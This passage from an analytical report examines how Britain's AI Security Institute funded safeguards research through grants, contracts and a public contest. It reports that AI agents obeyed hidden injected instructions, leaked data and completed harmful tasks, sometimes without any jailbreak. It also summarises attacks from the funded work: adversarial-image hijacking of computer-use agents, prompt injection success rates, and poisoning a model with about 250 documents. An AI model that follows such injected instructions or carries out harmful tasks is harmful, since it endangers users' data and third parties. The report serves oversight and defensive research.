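The fund's grants were therefore closer to contracts than most grants are, although the researchers still chose the question and ran the project once funded. That balance seems defensible for a £5 million programme meant to help a testing body, provided that outsiders can see what it produced. A rule that sponsors may advise but not vote would have removed much of the conflict with few drawbacks.

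### Payment

At launch, AISI planned to pay once the research was finished and it had approved a final evaluation report. It would consider earlier payments for completed milestones, but only case by case and only after the team had spent the money.

If a project cost £10,000 a month for a year, the launch terms would have required the team's employer to spend £120,000 before receiving anything, and then to wait for approval of the report. Unlike a large university, a non-profit with five staff may be unable to cover that spending until the money arrives, and some of the best-known work on jailbreaks comes from small organisations.

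The plan would also have given AISI a lot of power over the researchers, because a team that is owed its entire budget has a strong reason to write a final report its funder will like. There is no evidence that AISI meant to use the rule this way, and public bodies often withhold money to protect themselves in case the work is never delivered. But together with the sponsor's role, the rule would have given AISI influence over both the beginning and the end of a project.

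The AI Security Institute (AISI) changed the rule after three months. Its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* said that applicants had asked for a clearer, faster and more accessible programme, and that AISI would now pay monthly in arrears. In the £120,000 example, the employer would be owed one or two months' costs at a time, perhaps £20,000. The change was meant to help smaller organisations, but it also helped researchers stay independent, because most of the money would arrive before they wrote their conclusions.

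Monthly payments depend on progress against milestones, which are hard to set for research on attacks because a team can't promise to find a universal jailbreak by a given date. A milestone that required one would give the team a reason to choose an easy target or count a doubtful success. A better milestone would be to run an agreed set of attacks on three models and report the results, since a serious attempt that fails is also useful evidence.

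AISI made some smaller changes in its June update. It published guidance on which costs it would cover, because budgets had confused many applicants, and held a second webinar on 12 June where applicants could question its research teams. It also revised its priority areas to match the research agenda it had published in May. The March applicants had applied before that agenda came out, and AISI invited people to reapply.

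### Why did the fund close early?

The fund was originally due to stay open for more than a year. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a commercial copy of the March notice, gives the deadline as 31 March 2026. The government published a second notice on 3 July 2025. Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), which contains the data behind that notice, gives the deadline as 1 August. Applicants who had planned around the original deadline lost eight months, with about four weeks' warning.

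The notices give no reason for the change, but demand is a likely one. AISI had received more than 100 applications by early June, when it had money for 25 to 100 projects. At that rate, it would have had about 160 applications by August. One in four would have succeeded if AISI made 40 awards, and fewer than one in six if it made 25. Keeping the fund open until March would have created more work for AISI's researchers and disappointed more applicants, without increasing the money available.

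AISI opened the Alignment Project, a larger fund for alignment and control research, on 30 July 2025, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The Challenge Fund closed two days later. AISI evidently expected some of the same people to apply, because its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* addresses whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants could reuse their applications. Alignment researchers could apply to the new fund once the Challenge Fund closed, but those working on jailbreaks or prompt injection had no obvious replacement.

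The budget calendar may also have contributed. The British government's financial year ends on 31 March, and under the launch timetable AISI might not have decided on an application submitted on the last day until late October 2026, well into the next financial year.

### Who received the money?

No Challenge Fund award can be identified from public sources. AISI has named no winners on its grants page, and no university announcement or research paper crediting the fund has been found. There are therefore no public details of the teams, funding amounts, questions, methods or results of any safeguards research the fund may have supported.

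AISI has been more open about its other programmes. Its blog announced 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants in April 2025 and 60 projects under the Alignment Project in February 2026, but the blog's index lists no similar post for the Challenge Fund. The index is incomplete, since it omits the June 2025 update on the fund's terms, but the winners' names do not appear to have been published elsewhere either.

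The official notices don't establish that AISI awarded any of the £5 million. Contracts Finder lists the July notice, last edited on 27 October 2025, as a closed opportunity. Its standard wording for that status says the department may still be considering applicants or may have received no suitable offers. It would be surprising if AISI had turned down more than 100 applicants after helping some of them to rewrite their proposals, but the number of awards could be well below 25 if it didn't spend the whole budget.

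In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director wrote that the institute's funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals (Beaumont, 2025). That total covers several programmes, so it can't be used to calculate the Challenge Fund's success rate.

Government spending records may not fill the gap either. British departments publish lists of individual payments above £25,000. The switch to monthly payments was good for grant-holders, but it may have kept even the largest year-long awards off those lists, because a £200,000 grant paid in 12 equal instalments comes to about £16,700 a month.

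The lack of research papers is easier to explain than the lack of names, and it is too early to conclude from it that the research failed. A team that applied on the last day might have received a decision in October 2025 and started work in November. A year-long project would then have finished in November 2026, and its paper might not appear until well into 2027. Teams that applied in March 2025 could have finished sooner, but perhaps not by much if AISI took the full 30 weeks to decide.

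AISI hasn't published the number of Challenge Fund awards or the total it spent, and the need to protect sensitive projects can't explain this. Secrecy could be justified for some safeguards projects. For example, naming a team that is attacking the biological safeguards of an unreleased model might invite someone to steal its results. But this reason doesn't apply to most of the research the fund invited. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that a particular university had £150,000 to make monitors cheaper. AISI's list of Systemic AI Safety Grants gives the researchers, their institutions and project titles, and a similar list for the Challenge Fund could leave out the few sensitive cases.

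Until a list of funded projects appears, it would be a mistake to credit the fund with safeguards research that AISI published after March 2025. AISI presented the data-poisoning study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the tests of filtered protein models as its own or joint research, and its summaries don't mention the fund.

Even a short list of funded projects would help outside researchers, who currently risk proposing work that AISI has already paid for. It would also offer a first check on the sponsors' influence. If the winning projects closely resembled AISI's in-house research, that would support the worry that sponsors narrowed the range of projects, though AISI might instead have received few unusual proposals. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the original expressions of interest with the applications that teams submitted after working with their sponsors,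 and only AISI is likely to have both.

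## How much of the Systemic AI Safety Grants went to safeguards?

Of the 20 projects AISI has named as winners of its Systemic AI Safety Grants, one clearly aimed to attack, measure or improve safeguards. A looser rule for what counts as safeguards research raises the count to three, and a very loose one raises it to five. The low count is unsurprising because the programme's purpose was to look beyond AI models.

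### What "systemic" meant

The programme defined systemic safety as protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, contrasted it with model safety, which tries to make the models safer. If criminals asked a chatbot to help them attack a hospital's computers, model safety work would try to make the chatbot refuse, while systemic safety work would make the hospital harder to break into or help it keep treating patients after a break-in. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* used fake images as its example, and invited ideas for acting on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

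Most safeguards research falls outside that definition, but research on agents can fall within it. An agent that reads a company's email and makes its payments is both an AI system and part of the company's infrastructure, so a measure that stops an attacker from hijacking it protects both. The AI Security Institute listed "infrastructure for AI agents" among the topics it wanted when the programme opened, which gave security researchers a topic they could apply under.

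### From Seoul to the first phase

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government first called it *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, but applications didn't open until 15 October. By then Britain had a new government, and Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, presented the grants as a way to speed up AI adoption by building public trust.

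The first phase was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. It would fund about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, and the remaining £4.5 million would follow in later phases. Twenty grants at the maximum would total £4 million, but AISI's award announcement doesn't give the individual amounts.

The official call, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, described the awards as exploratory or proof-of-concept grants lasting 12 months. The project lead had to work for an eligible British organisation. Companies could apply, which the Challenge Fund did not allow, and up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Grant-holders would own their results but had to make reasonable efforts to publish them, and to release any software under an open-source licence unless the research councils agreed otherwise.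 Open release is a sensible default for public money, though a team that had built a working attack tool might need the exception.

### Who chose the projects?

Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s announcement of the awards. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist. AISI picked the final 20, fewer than one in 15 of the original applications.

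Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran the review: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly pays for university science, and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. The first-stage reviewers came from outside both UK Research and Innovation and AISI. The funders also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, as some funders do when reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. It is unclear whether they used random selection.

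The process was quick, with grants due to start on 5 February 2025, ten weeks after applications closed on 26 November 2024. Applicants were to hear about the shortlist by mid-December. AISI announced the winners in April.

This division of labour gave AISI less influence over the content of proposals than it had at the Challenge Fund, where its staff helped applicants revise them. Here people with no stake in AISI's research judged the proposals first, but AISI still made the final decision. It was supposed to base its choices on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. AISI hasn't published the panel's scores or the 62 shortlisted proposals it turned down, so it's impossible to tell from the list of winners whether few security researchers applied or AISI rejected them.

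### Sorting the 20 projects

This section classifies each project by its main stated aim. A project counts as safeguards or attack research if it aims to attack, measure or improve safeguards, including defences against agent hijacking. It counts as other technical security if it deals with a hostile person by technical means but mainly studies something other than safeguards, such as protecting data. The rest count as social or sectoral research.

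| Group | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or attacks | Agents that operate computers (Oxford) | 1 |
| Other technical security | Confidential AI inference (Imperial College London); locating people from images (Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology) | 2 |
| Social or sectoral: particular industries and services | Investment (Edinburgh); clinical AI (Newton's Tree); courts (Ulster); high-hazard industry (Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square); autonomous vehicles (Coventry) | 5 |
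| Social or sectoral: how AI agents decide and deal with each other | Games (Edinburgh); cooperation (King's College London); telecoms (Leeds); hard choices (Oxford) | 4 |
| Social or sectoral: work and public services | Workplace safety (Queen Mary); workforce skills (King's and two companies); the public sector (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) | 3 |
| Social or sectoral: information | Disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); agents that check information (Oxford, McGill and Mila) | 2 |
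| Social or sectoral: other | Learning from AI incidents (Nottingham); wearable devices (Glasgow and Edinburgh); resilience and accountability (East Anglia and Sussex) | 3 |

For most projects, the public evidence is a title and a phrase or two about the area, so someone with the full proposals might move a few to a different group. The four projects on agents' decisions are in the last group because nothing in their titles suggests an attacker, but they are fairly technical, and "sectoral" describes some of them poorly.

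Oxford's project, *The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents*, is the easiest to classify. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, project lead Adel Bibi said that it would identify risks and "attack surfaces", create new tests, and work towards certifying and defending agents. AISI filed the project under securing infrastructure, but it counts as safeguards research under the rule above, which covers research on how to take over an agent regardless of the funder's label.

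The Imperial and Southampton projects are harder to classify. Imperial's protects data as it passes between a user, a model and a cloud provider, none of which is assumed to be trustworthy. Southampton's concerns a clear kind of misuse, working out somebody's location from a photograph, and its title mentions mitigating the risk as well as assessing it. But its main published experiment measures what models can do and doesn't test any safeguard against an attacker.

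If safeguards include any technical protection against hostile people, both of those projects also count, for a total of three. If they include every project about an AI system that somebody might exploit, the projects on telecoms agents and wearable devices count too, for a total of five. The one project that meets the strict definition could have received up to £200,000, or 5% of the £4 million. Three projects could have received up to £600,000 (15%), and five up to £1 million (25%).

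### Hijacking an agent through a picture

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, then moving the mouse and typing. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could hijack such an agent with a subtly altered image. A person sees an ordinary desktop background or social media post, but when the agent captures the image in a screenshot, it abandons its task and does what the attacker chose. Filters that look for suspicious text are unlikely to detect the attack, because the instructions aren't in text.

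The researchers tested agents running on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 models in a simulated Windows environment. The altered area covered about a seventh of the screen. They tried to make the agents open a pornographic website or overload the computer's memory, and counted a success only if the agent produced the attacker's commands exactly. They also held back 12 user requests, and 12 screenshots for each of the two settings, to see whether the attack worked in situations it hadn't been prepared for.

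An image prepared for one request and one screen worked every time in that situation but never on a different screen. Images prepared for many situations at once did much better. The table gives their success rates when the model's output was least and most random, a setting the agent's operator can adjust.

| What was new to the attacker | Success, least random output | Success, most random output |
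|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the screen | 100% | 75% to 90% |
| The request, the screen and the software that reads the screen | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |
| The request and the screen, with the image appearing only after the agent had taken several steps | 42% to 67% | 38% to 45% |

The attack did not transfer well to a new model. One image, prepared against three Llama models together, succeeded at least 92% of the time on the two for which the paper gives detailed results, but it failed on a fourth Llama model. The attacker also needs the parameters of the target models. So the attack mainly threatens people whose agents run on open-weight models, and is much less of a danger to users of closed ones.

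This connects third-party attacks and the misuse of open-weight models, two threats that AISI's March 2025 note treats separately. The attacker uses a public copy of the model to prepare an attack on somebody else's agent, and the victim may have only opened a social media site.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest defences but don't test any. One defence is a checker that compares the agent's next action with the user's request without seeing the screen. Another is blurring or recompressing screenshots, which might also make the agent worse at reading them. Until better defences exist, they advise people to avoid these agents or run them on isolated systems with no sensitive data. The evaluations took about 300 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, which a university can afford on a £200,000 grant.

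The grant can't be credited with all of this. The paper says the "UK AISI Fast Grant" supports Bibi, one of its six authors, and lists many other funders. The paper first appeared in March 2025, within two months of the grant's planned start, so much of the original work was probably done before the money arrived.

### Finding people from their photographs

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) has a firmer link to AISI, because its acknowledgements list the project's grant. The researchers gave 25 models photographs with the location data removed and asked for a best guess of where each was taken, including coordinates. The images came from four collections, two from the photo-sharing site Flickr, one of street views, and one made to resemble social media posts.

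On the social media collection, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photographs within a kilometre of the correct location. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60%, and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, placed 36%. GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of street views within 100 kilometres. The models were therefore best at locating the sort of picture a stalker would be likely to have. About 85% of the social media images contained text, such as a sign, which probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of image.

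The 61% is less precise than it looks. The collection has 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, while the scores on the other collections have decimals. Unless the researchers rounded only this column, they probably used a sample of about 100. The margin of error would then be nearly 10 points either way, which is too wide to tell whether GPT-4.1 or Claude is better at this, though the scores would still show that both are good at it.

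OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location 61.4% of the time, largely because it refused, whereas the company's GPT-4.1 always answered. Both models were on sale in 2025, so a stalker who met a refusal could have switched models. Grainge and colleagues didn't try to get round the refusals, so their results measure how often a safeguard appeared, not how robust it was. They call for better protections but don't test any.

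### Sealing the connections between programs

Imperial's project, C3Infer, deals with a different attacker. A user might send private documents to an agent built by one company, which passes them to a model owned by another, with both running on a third company's computers. Confidential computing can already stop the cloud provider from reading a program's memory, but it doesn't prevent the agent or the model from leaking the documents through the connections it uses to communicate.

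c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, the project's website, lists two systems that address this. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, let sealed programs share a region of memory that the cloud provider can't see. Because the programs no longer need to encrypt everything they exchange, communication took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles. Sharing one copy of a language model between two programs also cut memory use by between 16.6% and 44.4%. But each program still had to trust the other not to leak what it received.

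*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Mica that removes that requirement. The user sets rules for which programs may communicate, and with whom, and the firmware blocks every other connection. The rules also cover any program that receives data from the agent, so the agent can't leak the documents through another program. An outsider can check the rules for the whole group before handing over any data. Mica added 7% to the code that users have to trust and 2% to 4% to start-up time, and loading the rules added about 1.5 seconds.

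The researchers assume that the hardware and firmware work correctly, and they do not address leaks through timing or attempts to shut the service down. Their prototype runs only on one design from the chip company Arm.

Mica wouldn't stop a chatbot from helping a criminal, so the strict count leaves it out. It could still limit the damage from agent hijacking. If an attacker took over the agent in the example, the agent might obey but would have no open route for sending the documents to the attacker. This resembles Davies's advice to keep track of what an agent can do, with firmware enforcing the limit. Mica can also conflict with other safeguards, because a company that can't read conversations can't monitor them for misuse. The company could put the monitor inside the sealed group, and Al Sadi and colleagues include "guarded LLMs" among the uses that Mica supports.

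### Did the second phase happen?

No AISI or government page found so far announces a second phase, although one was planned. In May 2024 the government said it would develop the most promising proposals into longer projects. AISI told applicants that a main test of the first phase would be whether it revealed good directions for larger grants in the second, and that details would follow.

The April 2025 award announcement covered only the next 12 months of research. A version of the AI Security Institute's grants page from about June 2025 stated that applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way, and it mentioned no further round. Trade websites give conflicting accounts of what happened next, but without an official call or list of awards, there is no good reason to believe that AISI spent the other £4.5 million on this programme.

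The Challenge Fund, which also covered societal resilience, may have taken its place. But no official document connects the two, and the fund opened a month after the first projects were due to start, too early to build on their results.

Oxford researchers Bibi and Philip Torr, who also worked on the AISI project, have a grant for follow-up work from Coefficient Giving, a private philanthropic organisation. It runs until June 2027, according to *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*, published by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The research will examine whether such attacks fail on unfamiliar models because today's techniques are weak or for some deeper reason, which the picture experiments left open. Much of the money will pay for access to leading closed models, where an attack that worked across models would do the most harm.

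## What did the UK institute buy through contracts, competitions and joint projects?

AISI's spending on safeguards is easier to trace through its contracts than through its grants. In 2024 it hired suppliers under at least eight contracts that covered safeguards, together worth about £3.1 million. It has also helped fund a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents, and its staff have worked with outside partners on data poisoning and open-weight models.

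### Eight contracts

The British government publishes notices of its contracts on two websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, which is mainly for larger purchases. The earliest relevant award is a contract with Trail of Bits, a New York security company, listed in Find a Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). The table lists that contract and seven others from the same year.

| Supplier | Value | Dates | What AISI ordered | Notice |
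|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | £255,600 | Signed 1 January 2024 | Evaluation of safety guardrails | Find a Tender |
| Faculty | £1,054,475 | 11 January to 11 April 2024 | Four items, one of them a "jailbreaking pipeline" | Contracts Finder |
| Gray Swan | £128,770 | 29 January to 25 March 2024 | Robust safeguards; measurement of offensive cyber abilities | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | £293,151 | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice | Contracts Finder |
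| Turing Innovations | £160,750 | 9 February to 21 May 2024 | Red teaming with human experts | Contracts Finder |
| Gray Swan | £440,000 | 28 June to 27 October 2024 | Tests of agents' safeguards; private cyber exercises | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | £459,875 | 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025 | New attacks, protections against them, and sets of harmful requests | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | £298,630 | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | A map of attacks on closed models and of their safeguards | Contracts Finder |

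Judging by their descriptions, the contracts with Trail of Bits and Turing Innovations and the later ones with Pattern Labs and Faculty were mainly about safeguards. These four came to about £1.2 million. The other four, worth £1.9 million, combined safeguards with other work, and the notices don't break down the price. The earlier contract with Faculty, a London AI company, was worth £1 million and covered jailbreaking, models that handle more than text, obscuring biological data, and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). An equal split would put about £264,000 into jailbreaking, but the real share could be much higher or lower.

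Contracts Finder (2024) appears to list Faculty's second contract twice. The two notices are from the same day and have the same reference number and dates, but their descriptions and price ranges differ.

AISI awarded the first five contracts without a competition. The science department said it chose Trail of Bits because nobody else could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". It gave the same reason for choosing Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, in the Find Tender notice *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. Neither notice describes the technical reasons, and both list price as the basis for the award even though each contract had only one bidder.

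AISI hired five companies for partly similar work in under six weeks, which makes it hard to believe that each was the only possible supplier. The haste can reasonably be defended, because AISI was two months old, few companies had experience of attacking language models, and developers were already giving it models to test. These five contracts account for about 61% of the money in the table.

For the last three contracts, AISI used a list of approved suppliers. The rules allow either a short competition or a direct purchase from the list, and the notices don't specify which AISI chose. Gray Swan and Faculty started work seven to eight weeks after bidding closed, and Pattern Labs after nearly 15 weeks. All three were quicker than the 30 weeks the Challenge Fund could take at launch. AISI could move even faster when a supplier was already under contract. It extended the Turing Innovations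 contract within two months of its start and raised the price by half, from £107,167 to £160,750.

### What Pattern Labs had to deliver

The second Pattern Labs contract is the best documented because PublicTechnology, a government technology news site, read its text. Pattern Labs was a young American security company and is now called Irregular. In the first month it had to agree the scope with AISI's safeguards researchers and write a plan for discovering attacks. For the next five months it would supply attacks, defences, reports and data as they became ready, and meet an AISI researcher every week. AISI could extend the work by three months.

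If Pattern Labs worked the full nine months, AISI paid it about £51,000 a month. That is roughly three times the monthly rate of the largest Challenge Fund grant, which would pay a research team less than £17,000 a month if spread over a year. The weekly meetings also let AISI change the direction of the work without rewriting the contract.

The specification covered jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and attacks that fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. The named targets were the systems behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model that already had successors. AISI wanted attacks that resembled those real criminals would use to get help with weapons, fraud or election interference. It excluded attacks that merely interrupt a service or steal users' data. AISI's concerns later went beyond the specification. In May 2025, a month before the contract's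 latest possible end date, its research agenda listed leaks of sensitive information among the main dangers of third-party attacks.

Politics may also have narrowed the work. Pattern Labs's contract also covered compiling requests that a model should refuse, and the first example it gave was a request for hate speech. Five months later, the government ruled out work on freedom of speech. It is not publicly known whether AISI changed the contract.

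The department published these contracts only in redacted form. BidStats' *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards*, a commercial copy of the Pattern Labs notice, lists the attachment as a redacted contract, and the later Gray Swan notice also has redacted documents. The notices include no finished reports, code or data. AISI has good reason to withhold working attacks, but it could publish how many each supplier delivered and how many still worked after the developer's fixes. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether £459,875 was a good price.

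### A fund inside a contract

A ninth contract may have paid for safeguards research indirectly. On 21 October 2024, AISI hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to run a fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The fund was meant to greatly increase AISI's supply of tests for dangerous capabilities. The notice also mentions AISI's research on refusals and jailbreaks, but it doesn't make clear whether the fund paid for any of it.

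The price is high for five months of administration, so most of it probably went to the people who built the tests. The department published the notice on 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract ended. The notice names a single supplier and none of the recipients, which makes spending on this grant-like programme even harder to follow than the Challenge Fund's.

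AISI kept looking for safeguards suppliers. In February 2025 it invited companies to an event in Stratford, east London, and listed five kinds of work it wanted, including research on new ways to reduce risk, such as safeguards, according to another Contracts Finder (2025) notice. But the large contracts that followed were for other work. In August 2025 AISI agreed to pay Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, £5 million for participants in experiments on how AI affects people, according to Find a Tender (2025). That contract was worth more than all eight in the table. A second £5 million contract listed on Find a Tender covers general research and evaluations. Neither Contracts Finder nor Find a Tender appears to list a later contract mainly for safeguards.

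### Why AISI bought AgentHarm

AISI's £440,000 contract with Gray Swan probably paid for much of AgentHarm, the set of tests for AI agents that AISI partly published in October 2024. The contract notice doesn't name AgentHarm, but it covers tests of whether attackers can get round an agent's safeguards. The contract ended the same month the tests came out, and Gray Swan and AISI staff wrote the accompanying paper together. The contract also paid for private hacking exercises, some testing a single skill and others simulating a whole attack.

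*AgentHarm* (2024) gives an AI agent a harmful job with several steps and a set of imitation tools, so that nothing real happens. For example, the agent might have to find someone's address, write a threatening message and send it. Most earlier safeguard tests checked whether a chatbot would answer a harmful question. *AgentHarm* scores how well the agent does the job as well as whether it agrees to try, so a jailbreak that makes the agent comply but leaves it unable to do the job well earns a low score. AISI's crime tests measured only compliance.

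The researchers found that leading models carried out many of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. They also found that simple universal jailbreaks written for chatbots could be adapted to agents, and that the jailbroken agents remained capable enough to complete the tasks. Refusal training built around conversations evidently didn't carry over reliably to actions.

*AgentHarm* withheld 30% of its tasks from publication, and its creators never sent them to a model through a public interface. A model trained on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, may refuse those without refusing similar ones. If a new model refused 95% of the public tasks but only 60% of the private ones, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would have good evidence that the developer's safeguards were fitted to the public tasks. AISI uses the private tasks when it tests models before release. Each test risks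 exposing the tasks, because they may pass through the developer's computers, so AISI has to replace them from time to time or get the developer's promise not to keep them.

A contract suited AgentHarm better than a grant because AISI needed a working product that ran in its own testing software, arrived by a set date and stayed partly secret. A grant-holder would normally want to publish all of it. Grants make more sense when nobody knows whether the product is possible. For example, AISI can't sensibly write a specification and set a delivery date for research into whether any form of unlearning can survive fine-tuning.

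The contract didn't prevent wider use. AISI reported thousands of downloads of the public part, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited it.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan and AISI, lists AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model.

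Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system, and connected them to 22 models from eight developers, including some unreleased models. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. The paper calls both methods prompt injection, though the first is closer to a jailbreak.

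Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. People often tried several times in one session, so the success rate per session was higher.

| What the attacker wanted | Success when writing to the agent | Success when hiding instructions in data | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
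| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A harmful goal that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Hidden instructions worked nearly five times as often as direct requests, and almost nine times as often for forbidden actions. If the averages give every session equal weight, about a third of sessions used hidden instructions, but these produced about 70% of the successes. These results support AISI's decision to treat third-party attacks as a separate problem, because a model that resists a malicious user may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

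Every model broke every type of rule at least occasionally. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, and a model's size or capability was a poor predictor of its resistance. AISI made the same point about capability in its trends report, using results from a public competition that was probably this one.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a permanent benchmark, taking up to five for each target behaviour on each model. The maximum for 44 behaviours and 22 models was 4,840, so nearly every model had failed nearly every test under several strong attacks. The researchers tried the selected attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised this to close to 100% for most models.

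The prizes cost less than 10 cents per attempt and about $2.80 per success. No contractor could match that, but these figures exclude Gray Swan's work, computing and judging. The attacks also seem to have varied in quality, since 4,700 were selected from more than 62,000. A contest is best for finding many different ways an agent can fail. Pattern Labs could investigate one weakness for weeks and report it privately, which an open contest can't do.

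AISI contributed money and staff. It coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. Automated systems made the first decision, and AISI's experts could settle appeals. In return, AISI got a share in the research, and evidence about unreleased models that its own small team could not have gathered in a month. The paper doesn't break down the sponsors' contributions, and neither procurement website appears to list a payment for AISI's share.

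### From one contest to a regular one

Gray Swan has since turned the idea into a recurring competition that covers only hidden instructions, which were the more successful kind of attack in 2025. It built the competition with AISI, the American centre (now CAISSI) and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. There was one round in late 2025, one in early 2026, and one each in April, June, July and August 2026.

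Entrants try to make an agent do something that its user can't undo, such as sending away private data, deleting files or moving money. The agents write code, operate computers and use other software, in tasks about as hard as current models can manage. The organisers share the attack data with both institutes, which can use it to test new models and to see whether a defence that worked in April still works in August, which requires more than one contest. The two governments are known to be partners in the design and to use the results, but their financial contributions aren't public.

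Reflection and other AI companies are sponsoring the next step, a three-week bounty, also run by Gray Swan, for attacks on agents in the form customers use. This is more realistic than a simulated shop or clinic. The companies' sponsorship suggests that public money may no longer be essential for this kind of contest, although AISI may still need to pay if it wants a say in which products people attack and who sees the results.

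### Bounties and human jailbreakers

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own bounty programme to offer payment for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps models act as agents. Such tests help AISI decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, but they don't show whether the safeguards work. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on whether the software industry's methods for reporting flaws would suit AI safeguards. AISI contributed staff time to this work rather than prize money.

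AISI has not published results from the studies of human jailbreakers that it planned in May 2025. It could now run them through its contract with Prolific, which provides for about 20 "uplift" studies measuring how much AI helps people with a task. These would average 200 participants working for about four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. The contract notice doesn't mention jailbreaking, but one more study of the same size could test AISI's belief that a novice would need far longer than an expert to defeat the best safeguards. AISI's seven-hour figure would be much more informative if readers knew whether ordinary people gave up after one hour or succeeded after 20.

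### Research with partners

Some of AISI's most important work on safeguards has come from joint projects with no published payment. The clearest example is the October 2025 data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that about 250 documents could be enough to poison a model, regardless of the model's size. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data. If that share were 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on a billion documents would take a million. Anyone with a few websites could publish 250 documents, so a developer can't rely on the quantity of its data for protection.

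The models in the study were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and they learned a fairly harmless behaviour. Even so, the result means a defence must now find a few hundred bad documents among billions, rather than detect that a large part of the collection looks odd. AISI contributed staff to the project, but its public summary doesn't say who paid for the computing.

AISI has also used partnerships to study open-weight models, the area it ranked below its two main goals. Its staff worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, on removing material about biological threats from language models' training data. The filtered models resisted a good deal of later fine-tuning, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. AISI's October 2026 study of protein models was less encouraging, because fine-tuning might undo the filtering in those models.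 Together, the results suggest that filtering has to be tested separately for each kind of model, which is expensive because a proper test means retraining the model from scratch on different data.

AISI usually provides developers with testers in exchange for access to systems that outsiders can't otherwise reach. It has described voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve the security of their models, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. This saves public money, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement because, unlike a contractor, it has no obligation to deliver.

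### Suppliers who also work for developers

Several of AISI's suppliers work with the companies whose models AISI tests. Pattern Labs advertised its services to AI laboratories, promising them confidence that nobody was misusing or stealing their work. Gray Swan's contests take money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and then rank those companies' models against their competitors'. (The two suppliers also share an address in Wilmington, Delaware, in AISI's notices, but it is probably the office of a company that handles registrations.)

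A supplier may go easy on developers who are its best customers. The Federation of American Scientists has made a similar complaint about developers who choose their own testers, and hiring the same testers with public money wouldn't fully solve the problem. A company that helps AISI write private tests also learns what AISI will look for, and could use that knowledge, even unintentionally, when it advises a developer on how to prepare. AgentHarm's private tasks would lose their value if this happened.

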